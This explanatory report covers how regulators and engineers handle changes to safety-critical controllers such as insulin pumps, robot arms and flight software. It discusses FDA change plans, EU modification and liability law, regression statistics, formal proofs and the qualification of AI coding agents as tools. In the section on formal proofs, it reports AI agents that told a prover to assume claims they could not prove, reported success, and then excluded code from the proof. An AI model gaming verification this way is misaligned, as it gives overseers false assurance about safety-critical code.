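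The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to use it. She also objects that the paper doesn't explain how makers should define the requirements that acceptance criteria are based on.

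Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when the device can injure someone before anyone reviews the data. Suppose 40,000 people wear a pump and have severe low glucose 10.8 times per 100 person-years, the rate in the comparison group of the iLet trial. They would have about 83 cases a week, and an update that raised the rate by half would add about 41 in the first week. If wearers reported their cases promptly, the company would soon notice, but by then dozens of people would have needed help from someone else because of the update. Sending the update to 400 wearers first would limit the harm, but the company would expect less than one case a week and could take months to detect the same increase.

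The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA's first paper on changing AI devices appeared in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

### Plans in other countries

Japan has had a similar procedure since 2020. A maker can have the regulator confirm a plan for future changes, and then notify the regulator of each change instead of applying again. Canada's 2025 guidance on devices that use machine learning also allows makers to include a PCCP in a licence application. Britain's regulator published joint principles for such plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, but according to Chen, it was still exploring the approach in 2026. The EU's AI Act also has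 a provision for changes that a provider determines in advance.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national authorities coordinate their rules, published a final document on PCCPs on 6 August 2026. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the document recommends much the same three parts for a plan as the FDA does, keeps changes within the original intended use and makes plans optional. Unlike section 515C, the document covers only software. It also says that some countries may let makers adjust a plan slightly without new authorisation, and that differences between countries may complicate a maker's plans.

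These differences could remove much of the benefit of advance approval for a pump sold in several countries. If the FDA has authorised the plan but another country's regulator has not, the maker may be able to set *a* to 0.4 in American pumps at once while it waits for permission elsewhere. It then has to either support two versions of the software or delay the safer filter for everyone until the last regulator decides.

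## When European law treats a changed machine as a new one

The EU regulates most products when they first reach the market or enter service, and it treats an old product as a new one after a change that counts as a "substantial modification". The product must then be assessed again, and whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, even if that is the customer.

In this conformity assessment, the maker shows that the product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration saying so and applies the CE marking. The maker may do all of this alone for most machinery, but for some products it must involve a notified body, which is a testing organisation designated by a national government.

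The European Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on product rules, treats a changed product as new if its performance, purpose or type differs in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and either the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Two recent laws have their own definitions.

### Two definitions of one term

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, whom it calls providers. These systems include AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, covers factory robots, presses, saws and many other machines, but not aircraft or ordinary cars. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027.

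| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | An AI system already on the market or in service | A machine or related product already on the market or in service, "by physical or digital means" |
| Which changes never count | Those "foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" | Those "foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" |
| What the change must do | Affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, or alter the system's intended purpose | Affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk |
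| Further condition | None | The danger requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength |

The further condition for machinery can produce odd results. Suppose a change makes a robot arm more likely to fling a part out of its gripper. If a plain steel fence would protect people well enough, the owner can put one up without changing the safety control system, and the change to the arm is not substantial. If people need to walk in and out, the owner may have to install a light curtain, which stops the arm when someone breaks a beam. The safety control system must process the curtain's signal, so the same change to the arm is substantial. The test in the recitals, which explain a law but do not override its articles, is looser and depends on whether the change requires "new significant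 protective measures".

The definitions also differ on when the manufacturer must have planned a change. The AI Act requires the plan to exist by the first conformity assessment, whereas the Machinery Regulation sets no deadline. Read literally, the regulation would let a manufacturer design a risky update five years after the sale and call it planned. Its recitals support a narrower reading, because under them manufacturers should cover future software updates in the risk assessment they make before the sale. A general statement in that assessment that updates will follow would hardly show that the manufacturer foresaw the twelve-line patch.

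Importers and distributors face a stricter rule. They count as the manufacturer if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected", even if the change doesn't require a new guard. A dealer who installs a patch before delivering a robot could therefore take on duties that a factory installing the same patch would not.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

*Article 43* of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. "May affect" is a lower threshold than "is affected", the wording in the Act's definition of substantial modification, and a careful provider would use the recital's lower threshold.

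The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system is not substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes.

This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but the Act doesn't include detailed advice like the FDA's on what a plan should contain and how many changes it should list. The notified body that assesses an insulin pump with a learned glucose model would have to judge whether a description of the planned changes is specific enough to count as "pre-determined". If it accepted a vague description, the pump could change a great deal without being assessed again.

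The exception concerns systems that adapt automatically, so it would not cover new source code from an agent at the maker's office. The maker would have to show that the code was foreseen in the first assessment, which is difficult for the same reasons that an open-ended FDA plan is difficult. These rules would not apply to the twelve-line patch, because an ordinary filter is not an AI system. Whether the patched pump needed a new assessment would depend on the EU's medical device rules.

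### Oversight of the machine in use

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

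This duty concerns what the system does and doesn't determine who approves changes to it. A hospital could give a nurse a stop button and good training, and the software could still retrain itself every night within its pre-determined limits without anyone having to approve each new version. The nurse would also have trouble noticing that retraining had erased a rarely used response.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

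These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

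A provider that sells at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The AI Act's recitals treat "significant change" as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The rule spares makers from redesigning products already on sale, but gives them a reason to hold back improvements. A company with an older pump might keep a slow glucose model because replacing it with a better one would make the pump subject to the whole Act.

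The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of the AI Act that already contained cars and aircraft, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to AI in all these products. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, concludes that in principle a machine maker will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, risk management, record-keeping and several other subjects.

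The list of provisions to carry over omits one that would help factories. When a customer or another company becomes the new provider of an AI system, the AI Act as amended requires the original provider to cooperate, hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A factory that becomes the manufacturer of a modified robot needs the same help, but will have to secure it by contract unless the Commission goes beyond the list.

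### Machines that change their own rules

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess systems whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near and keeps learning what people look like. The requirement applies whether the maker sells the system separately or builds it into a machine. If it is built in, the body assesses only that system and not the rest of the machine.

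The maker can ask the body to examine a representative design, to approve and supervise its whole quality system, or to examine each machine individually, but it cannot assess the safety system without the body. A maker of chainsaws or metal presses can do its own assessment if it follows harmonised standards, the European standards that the law accepts as evidence of compliance. Lawmakers reserved the stricter treatment for seriously risky products that also meet a further condition, such as a lack of standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk, both of which apply to safety systems that learn.

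The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but one trained once and then locked is harder to classify, because machine learning produced its behaviour but that behaviour no longer evolves. A maker would be wise to settle this with a notified body before designing a product around a locked model.

The regulation also limits what a machine may change by itself. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators, including technicians, may then change settings or rules in a way that "could lead to hazardous situations", even while the machine is learning. A manufacturer that wanted a routine to tune the filter setting *a* between 0.1 and 0.6 would have to show that no value in that range, and no change from one value to another, could create a hazard.

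A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The system must record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. Machinery in general must keep a log of new safety software versions for five years after each upload. Authorities can use these records to establish which version was running when someone got hurt. But no rule requires a person to approve each change the machine makes within its limits.

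### Who pays for a defective update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence, and it explicitly treats software as a product.

The 1985 directive allowed a manufacturer to defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. The new directive, which replaces it, keeps this defence but withdraws it when the defect comes from a software update, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. Consenting to another company's change counts as control, as does being able to supply updates. A manufacturer that can update its robot arms remotely can therefore be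 liable for sending a defective update or failing to send one needed for safety, though generally not for an owner's failure to install it.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part the modification did not affect. If safety law already defines substantial modification for the product, the directive uses that definition. The choice between a steel fence and a light curtain could therefore help decide who compensates an injured worker. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for claims.

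### The patch in a robot arm

Suppose a robot arm works beside people without a fence. A sensor in its wrist measures force 500 times a second, a filter smooths the readings, and the controller stops the arm if the force suggests it has hit someone. A vendor's AI agent proposes a twelve-line patch, and the factory owner accepts it.

The filter then registers 90 per cent of a sudden force in 8 milliseconds instead of 22. An arm moving at one metre a second travels 14 millimetres less in that time, which could prevent a broken finger. But if the arm holds a powered screwdriver vibrating 100 times a second, the filter passes about 52 per cent of the vibration, up from 19 per cent. The controller may misclassify the vibration as a collision and stop so abruptly that a heavy part flies out of the gripper. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to prevent a machine from dropping or ejecting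 what it holds.

The agent cannot be the manufacturer, because the regulation defines a manufacturer as a natural or legal person. That leaves the companies involved.

| Situation | Manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation | Probably liable as manufacturer for a defect in the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The arm's maker supplies the patch, and its original risk assessment covered it | The arm's maker | The arm's maker |
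| The arm's maker supplies an unplanned patch that makes a light curtain necessary | Whoever carries out the modification | The arm's maker, because it kept control |
| An independent vendor supplies the same patch without the maker's consent | Whoever carries out the modification, probably the owner | The vendor for its software, and perhaps the owner for the modified arm |
| Any of them supplies a patch that requires no new protection | The arm's maker | Whoever supplied the patch |

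The two laws can therefore hold different companies responsible for the same twelve lines of code. The Machinery Regulation does not define "carrying out" a modification. If the vendor installs the patch remotely under a maintenance contract, the vendor has more plausibly carried out the modification than the owner. If the owner could refuse the patch but loads it onto the arm, the owner has probably carried out the modification, even if nobody at the factory can read the code. A contract can settle who bears the costs, but it cannot relieve the owner of duties that the regulation imposes.

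An owner who becomes the manufacturer must assess the risks again, prepare technical documentation, sign a new declaration of conformity and keep the records for ten years. If the arm is part of a production line, these duties apply only to the machines whose safety the patch affects. The authorities may ask for the source code, which the vendor may never have given the owner.

The patched filter is fixed code and does not learn, so the owner would normally not need a notified body. A factory could therefore accept AI-written code for a safety function and certify the result itself. ISO 26262 would require a reviewer from outside the team for comparable work on a car's brakes. Self-assessment under the Machinery Regulation involves no independent reviewer, but the owner should hire one anyway.

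If the patch is not substantial, nobody has to repeat the conformity assessment, however many such patches follow. A separate EU directive on work equipment still requires the owner, as an employer, to arrange a special inspection after any modification that could make the machine unsafe. Before accepting any patch, the owner should ask the arm's maker to state in writing whether the original risk assessment covered it. If the maker will not do so, the owner should refuse the patch or prepare to be treated as the manufacturer.

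## Regression evidence for a changed controller

Whoever approves a patch to a controller, whether a verifier at an aircraft supplier, a carmaker's release manager or the owner of a factory robot, needs evidence that the patched controller still safely does what the old one did. Engineers call this regression evidence. The weakest kind comes from rerunning old tests, which may take minutes. The strongest is a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input, but only for the properties someone specified.

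### Old tests, new tests and coverage

The easiest check is to rerun the tests that the baseline passed. A failure shows that the patch changed something, but a pass is weaker evidence than it looks because engineers wrote those tests for the slow filter. They had no need to test how an aircraft responds to a vibration that the slow filter mostly removed, so even a suite of several thousand tests may not cover it. Engineers can find out how sensitive a suite is by adding errors to the code on purpose. For example, if they set *a* to 0.9 and every test still passes, the suite provides no evidence about *a*.

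Change impact analysis helps engineers choose better tests. An engineer starts with the changed lines and lists everything that uses their result, then everything that uses those results, and so on until the list stops growing. Zietsman explains that under DO-178C every requirement must trace forward to the code and to test cases, so the engineer can go from each item on the list to the tests that check it. Any item without a suitable test needs a new test.

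Suppose the suite has 4,000 tests, and 300 of them involve the filtered measurement. Running only those 300 saves time but relies on the list being complete. If the whole suite can run overnight on a server, the company should run it all and use the analysis mainly to find missing tests. Selection is more useful for tests that need a pilot, a test track or a volunteer.

The analysis follows links in code and documents, but those links don't capture every effect. On an aircraft, a control surface can shake the controller's sensor through the airframe. No variable in the program connects the two, so an engineer or AI agent who traces only the code will miss this feedback loop.

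Structural coverage measures which parts of the code the tests have executed. It is good at exposing untested code, but the line that updates the filter's estimate contains no decision, so a single test covers it completely. Coverage would be 100 per cent whether *a* was 0.5, 0.05 or 5. It also can't reveal missing code, such as a check for stray readings.

### Simulators, shadow running and field data

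In a simulation, the software sends commands to a model of an aircraft, a car or a human body, and the model responds. In a hardware-in-the-loop trial, engineers connect the real controller to equipment that generates its sensor signals and reacts to its commands in real time. This also exposes faults in timing, memory and wiring. The patch needs such a trial because its main danger comes from feedback.

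*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, points out that the fidelity of the model limits simulation, while physical tests cover only some situations for a limited time. A simulation that treats the airframe as rigid can't reveal problems the patched controller might have when the real airframe bends.

Engineers can also feed the software random inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes turning from proofs to fuzzing because fuzzing found real bugs in programs with millions of lines of code. Fuzzing does not guarantee that the software is correct, and it needs an oracle, a way of deciding whether each output is right. The old version can serve as the oracle for behaviour that should stay the same, but not for the filter, because the old and new filters are supposed to disagree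 on almost every reading.

In shadow running, the new version runs on machines in service and receives the same readings as the old one. It calculates its own commands, which the company records but the machine does not carry out. If 40,000 pumps each took a reading every five minutes, the company would get about 11.5 million real readings a day, including noise and sensor faults.

Shadow running doesn't test feedback, because the new filter's commands never take effect. Suppose the new filter would have cut insulin at 3 a.m. The old filter, still in control, keeps delivering it, and glucose keeps falling. Every later command from the new filter then responds to a situation it might have prevented. Shadow running is therefore good evidence of how the new filter handles noise, but poor evidence of whether it makes the control loop unstable.

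Field data are the only evidence collected while the new version controls real machines. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases software in stages, ties each stage to a cautious statistical estimate of future safety, and expands the release as safe operation accumulates. Field data can still miss rare dangers and unreported incidents, and users bear any harm from problems that earlier tests missed.

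### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run long enough that a controller failing at rate λ would have at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to α, which is 0.05 here, gives

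T = −ln(α) / λ

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a test must run without a failure for about three times the average interval between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 machines running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 12.5 days |
| One failure in a million hours | 3 million | 3.4 years |
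| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | 3,420 years |

A single machine would need about 342,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need about 143 years, and the airlines would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

The last row reflects a real target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil airliners, although the requirement excluded software faults. They calculate that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems, but they object that nobody can show by testing that complex software meets it.

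Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. At that failure rate, the average wait for the first failure would be more than a million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000.

One possible shortcut is for engineers to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

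Simulation can make such long tests feasible for slow controllers. An insulin pump that takes 12 readings an hour would process 36 billion readings in 3 billion hours. At one millisecond per simulated reading, 100 processors could finish in about four days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are trustworthy. For the pump, the greatest doubt would be whether the simulated body responds to insulin as real people do.

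The formula also assumes that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long test. A billion simulated nights based on the same 50 patients provide much less evidence than a billion independent nights would.

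Aviation authorities do not ask for a measured failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that the available prediction methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". DO-178C requires evidence of careful work instead. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this approach demands a very low failure probability and then accepts evidence that cannot demonstrate it. Some engineers, however, argue that if nobody can measure the rate, asking for a number invites self-deception.

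The approver of a flight-control patch has to decide without 3 billion hours of evidence, and should treat a few thousand failure-free hours only as a check for common faults. For a less demanding target, such as one failure in 10,000 hours, a company can and should run the test.

### What the old version's record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, since even a one-line change can make reliable software fail every time. Millions of hours of safe operation by the baseline are therefore not enough to show that the patched version is safe, even if the patch changes only twelve lines and starting again from zero seems wasteful.

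In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) examine what an assessor can conclude from believing that a new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old software fails on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new version is at least as good. Before the new version is tested, its worst-case expected failure rate is about one in ten demands. Nearly all of this comes from the remaining 10 per cent of doubt, which includes the possibility that the new version always fails.

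An assessor might start with the beliefs that were justified for the old version and update them with tests of the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that the resulting assessment can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly more reliable.

Suppose that, before testing, the old version of a controller was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one use in ten. Fifty successful tests almost rule out the bad case and leave an expected failure rate of about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose the new version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one use in a hundred. It is better, but its faults are harder to detect, so after 50 successful tests its expected failure rate is still about 1 in 265.

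*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds a similar paradox for self-driving cars. In one scenario, version A needs 69 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is 100 times safer than human drivers. Version B needs 170 million miles to support the same claim, even though A has already completed its miles and the assessor is 80 per cent confident that B is at least as safe as A. The assessor had direct grounds for believing that A met its safety goal, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A.

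Evidence gathered before a change can still count after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) observes that assessors often either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. In the paper's example, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a self-driving car's new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. A thousand failure-free scenarios under the old conditions then replace about 120 under the new ones. The season changes in this example but the software does not, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Old evidence might deserve less credit after the twelve-line patch, because weather statistics can show that summer roads are easier, but no comparable statistics exist for a new filter.

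When a company fixes a fault after a failed test, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix made no difference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025). Restarting the count at zero is less cautious, although it may seem strict.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

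Many controllers make mistakes often enough for the mistakes to be counted. Suppose a pump's alarm has a sensitivity of 92 per cent, meaning that it detects 92 per cent of low-glucose episodes in time. A maker that changes the filter wants to show that the alarm has not become noticeably worse.

Finding no significant difference between the versions is not enough. With 100 episodes for each version, an ordinary test would miss a fall from 92 to 85 per cent about two times in three. A maker would therefore be more likely to pass if it collected too little data.

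A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. The maker must collect enough data to reject this assumption. It chooses the margin beforehand as the largest loss it would accept, such as 2 percentage points. It also fixes two error rates. If it sets a one-sided error of 2.5 per cent and power of 80 per cent, a version that is exactly 2 points worse passes one time in 40, and a version that is just as good as the old one passes four times in five.

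If the maker tests each version on a separate sample, the number of positive cases (real episodes of low glucose) needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 0.02²

which is about 2,900. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number to about 11,500. If only one recording in 50 contains an episode of low glucose, even the 2-point margin requires about 145,000 recordings per version.

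Running both versions on the same recordings can considerably reduce the number of episodes needed, because only episodes where the versions disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 4 per cent of episodes, with half favouring each version, about 785 episodes are enough. This method works for an alarm but not for the dosing software, because the recorded glucose already reflects the old version's doses.

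*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a net gain can hide failures in cases that the previous version handled correctly. If the new alarm catches 50 episodes that the old one missed, and misses 30 that the old one caught, its sensitivity has improved. But if most of those 30 episodes happened to small children, the maker should not release the new alarm. A reviewer should therefore examine each newly missed case, and the maker should add it to the tests for every later version.

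The sample must also resemble the people who use the pump. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems, including updates that developers judge safe because they match earlier versions on safety benchmarks. Confidence in such a comparison depends on how representative the tests are, and past results cannot guarantee future behaviour.

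### Small losses over many updates

An error rate that seems acceptable for one update can be too high for a series. Suppose an AI agent proposes 20 successive updates, each exactly 2 points worse than the version it would replace. Each has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a fresh test. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) states that the chance of at least one safety violation over several generations of a robot cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each generation, whether or not the violations are independent. A company can therefore set a limit on total risk and divide it among the updates. To keep the total at 2.5 per cent over 20 updates, it would allow each one 0.125 per cent, and the alarm would need about 5,500 positive cases per version instead of 2,900.

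Stricter tests do not prevent drift, the accumulation of small permitted losses over successive updates. If each new version may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 92 to 72 per cent over ten updates without any update exceeding its margin. Losses well inside the margin are the more likely danger, because versions with smaller losses pass more easily. With 2,900 cases per version, an alarm that is half a point worse passes more often than not.

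The remedy is to compare every candidate with both the original baseline and the current version, as the FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends. Comparing with the baseline limits the total loss to 2 points, however many updates there are. Comparing with the current version protects improvements. If the fifth version reached 95 per cent, a company that compared the sixth only with the original could accept a score of 90.

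Reusing a test set can also make a changed controller look better than it is. Suppose an AI agent writes 100 equally good versions of the alarm and keeps the one that scores highest on a set of 2,900 cases. If their errors are independent, luck alone will make the winner look about 1.3 points better than it is, which is more than half the margin. This can happen even if the agent sees only the scores and not the cases. A company should therefore choose among candidates with one set of data, test the winner once on another, and replace the second set after a fixed number of uses.

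Checking every update may reduce performance. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment in which robot software went through repeated upgrades. The final task success rate was 72.9 per cent without checks before activation and 67.4 per cent with them, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.094). The checks reduced the rate of unsafe activations from 60 per cent to zero. Most makers of brakes or pumps would readily accept lower task success for that reduction, though the zero covers only the faults that occurred in the experiment.

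### What a formal proof can establish

A formal proof can cover all of a program's behaviour, which tests only sample. If a is between 0 and 1, simple algebra proves that the filter's estimate always lies between its previous value and the new reading. If a is 0.5, the estimate covers 93.75 per cent of any sudden change after four readings. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument, can confirm such facts for every possible input.

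DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, allows an applicant to replace some reviews and tests with proofs. The applicant must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it could be false, and must justify every assumption. If proofs replace the tests of the low-level requirements, the applicant can no longer measure which code those tests executed, and must instead show that the proofs cover every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts. Some tests on the real computer are still required.

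Until recently, most projects did not use proofs because they took too much work. Donaldson gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. When its developers added one feature, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. Critics had warned of this problem in 1979, arguing that a modified program might be as hard to verify as the original. A company that updates its controllers every month could not use this method.

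AI has considerably reduced the work of writing proofs. According to Donaldson, the best models of late 2025 were much better at it than earlier ones. The proof assistant rejects incorrect proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas, or intermediate results, to an off-the-shelf coding agent not specialised for theorem proving, and letting it write each complete proof in its own way. The proof agent in *RAIN* (2026) succeeded on more than 90 per cent of its tasks from a project published after its language model, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

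In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. The prover confirmed 49,280 claims about roughly 78,000 lines of code. For one component, a human supervisor spent roughly six hours, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work by hand. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in supervision but describes this single comparison as only illustrative.

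*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with an AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, or $12.60 a goal. At that rate, a dozen lines of filter code, which might produce 50 goals, would cost about $630 to prove. The main benefit for regression evidence is that a company could afford to repeat the proof for every release.

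Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, looks forward to a time when people no longer need to read AI-generated code because it comes with a proof. In safety-critical work, they would still have to read the specification, the precise statement of what the code should do. One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in an encryption key calculation. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error appeared only when the software tried to communicate with another program. The patch could fail in the same way if the specification requires the filter to register a sudden change within four readings but doesn't mention vibration. The proof would succeed, but the aircraft might still shake.

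Philipp also caught an agent telling the prover to assume some claims the agent could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. An approver should therefore ask for a list of every assumption and exclusion, and have someone other than the agent's operator check it.

Finally, a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its computer. Suppose the filter stores whole numbers and rounds each correction towards zero. If a is 0.2, a difference of 4 units produces a correction of 0.8, which rounds to 0, so the estimate stays 4 units wrong indefinitely. A proof in ordinary algebra would miss this. The compiler, which translates the source code for the processor, may also introduce errors. A proof that assumes memory is reliable offers no protection against a flipped bit like the one suspected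 in the A320 incident.

The software that a verified program relies on can be faulty. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program. The fuzzing found a memory error in the supporting software of Lean, the system used to verify zlib, which the proof did not cover. For the patched filter, engineers should combine a proof of the code with tests of the compiled version on the real computer, and have a specialist in airframes, brakes or diabetes review the specification.

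## Whether an AI that proposes code is a tool, an author or a reviewer

Safety standards assign work to people and let them use tools. The people must be competent and, for some work, independent. A company may have to qualify a tool, which means showing that it can trust the tool enough to skip some checks on its output. An AI agent that writes a patch does a programmer's job but cannot be held responsible for the result, so DO-178C and ISO 26262 in effect treat it as a tool. How much the company must prove about the agent depends mainly on which checks people still do.

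### Tool qualification for aircraft software

A company must qualify a tool if it relies on the output without fully verifying it, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* explains. DO-178C sorts such tools by three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
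- Criterion 2: the tool performs a check and could miss an error, and the company uses the result to justify dropping other work as well.
- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the company drops only the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
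|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-330 lists the work for each level. At TQL-1, the tool's developer needs roughly the same evidence for the tool as for level A flight software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that searches code for errors mathematically, describes what it would take to qualify that program for checking aircraft software. A company would need a specification of what the tool should do and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving faults, and controls to ensure developers use the qualified version.

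The user of a tool is responsible for qualifying it, and each qualification covers only one application, according to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021). An AI vendor could help by supplying requirements and test reports, but it could not sell a coding agent already qualified for every aircraft.

### Tool confidence for vehicle software

ISO 26262 assigns each tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on two judgements, tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD). Tool impact is TI2 if the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company would very probably prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if the chance is moderate, and TD3 if it is low or unknown. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 is at TCL1 and requires no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL2 if it is rated TD2, and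 at TCL3 if it is rated TD3.

The name "tool confidence level 1" (TCL1) is misleading, because the rating is not evidence that a tool is reliable. Validas, a German company that sells tool qualification, explains in *tool qualification for high risk ai applications* that a company with a TCL1 tool should not rely on it and must check its output. Checking everything by hand can cost more than qualifying the tool.

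At TCL2 and TCL3, the company can cite experience with the tool, evaluate how its developer built it, validate it by testing, or use a tool developed to a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool used on ASIL D software, ISO 26262 recommends the last two methods most strongly.

An agent working on the twelve-line patch could fall almost anywhere in the two schemes.

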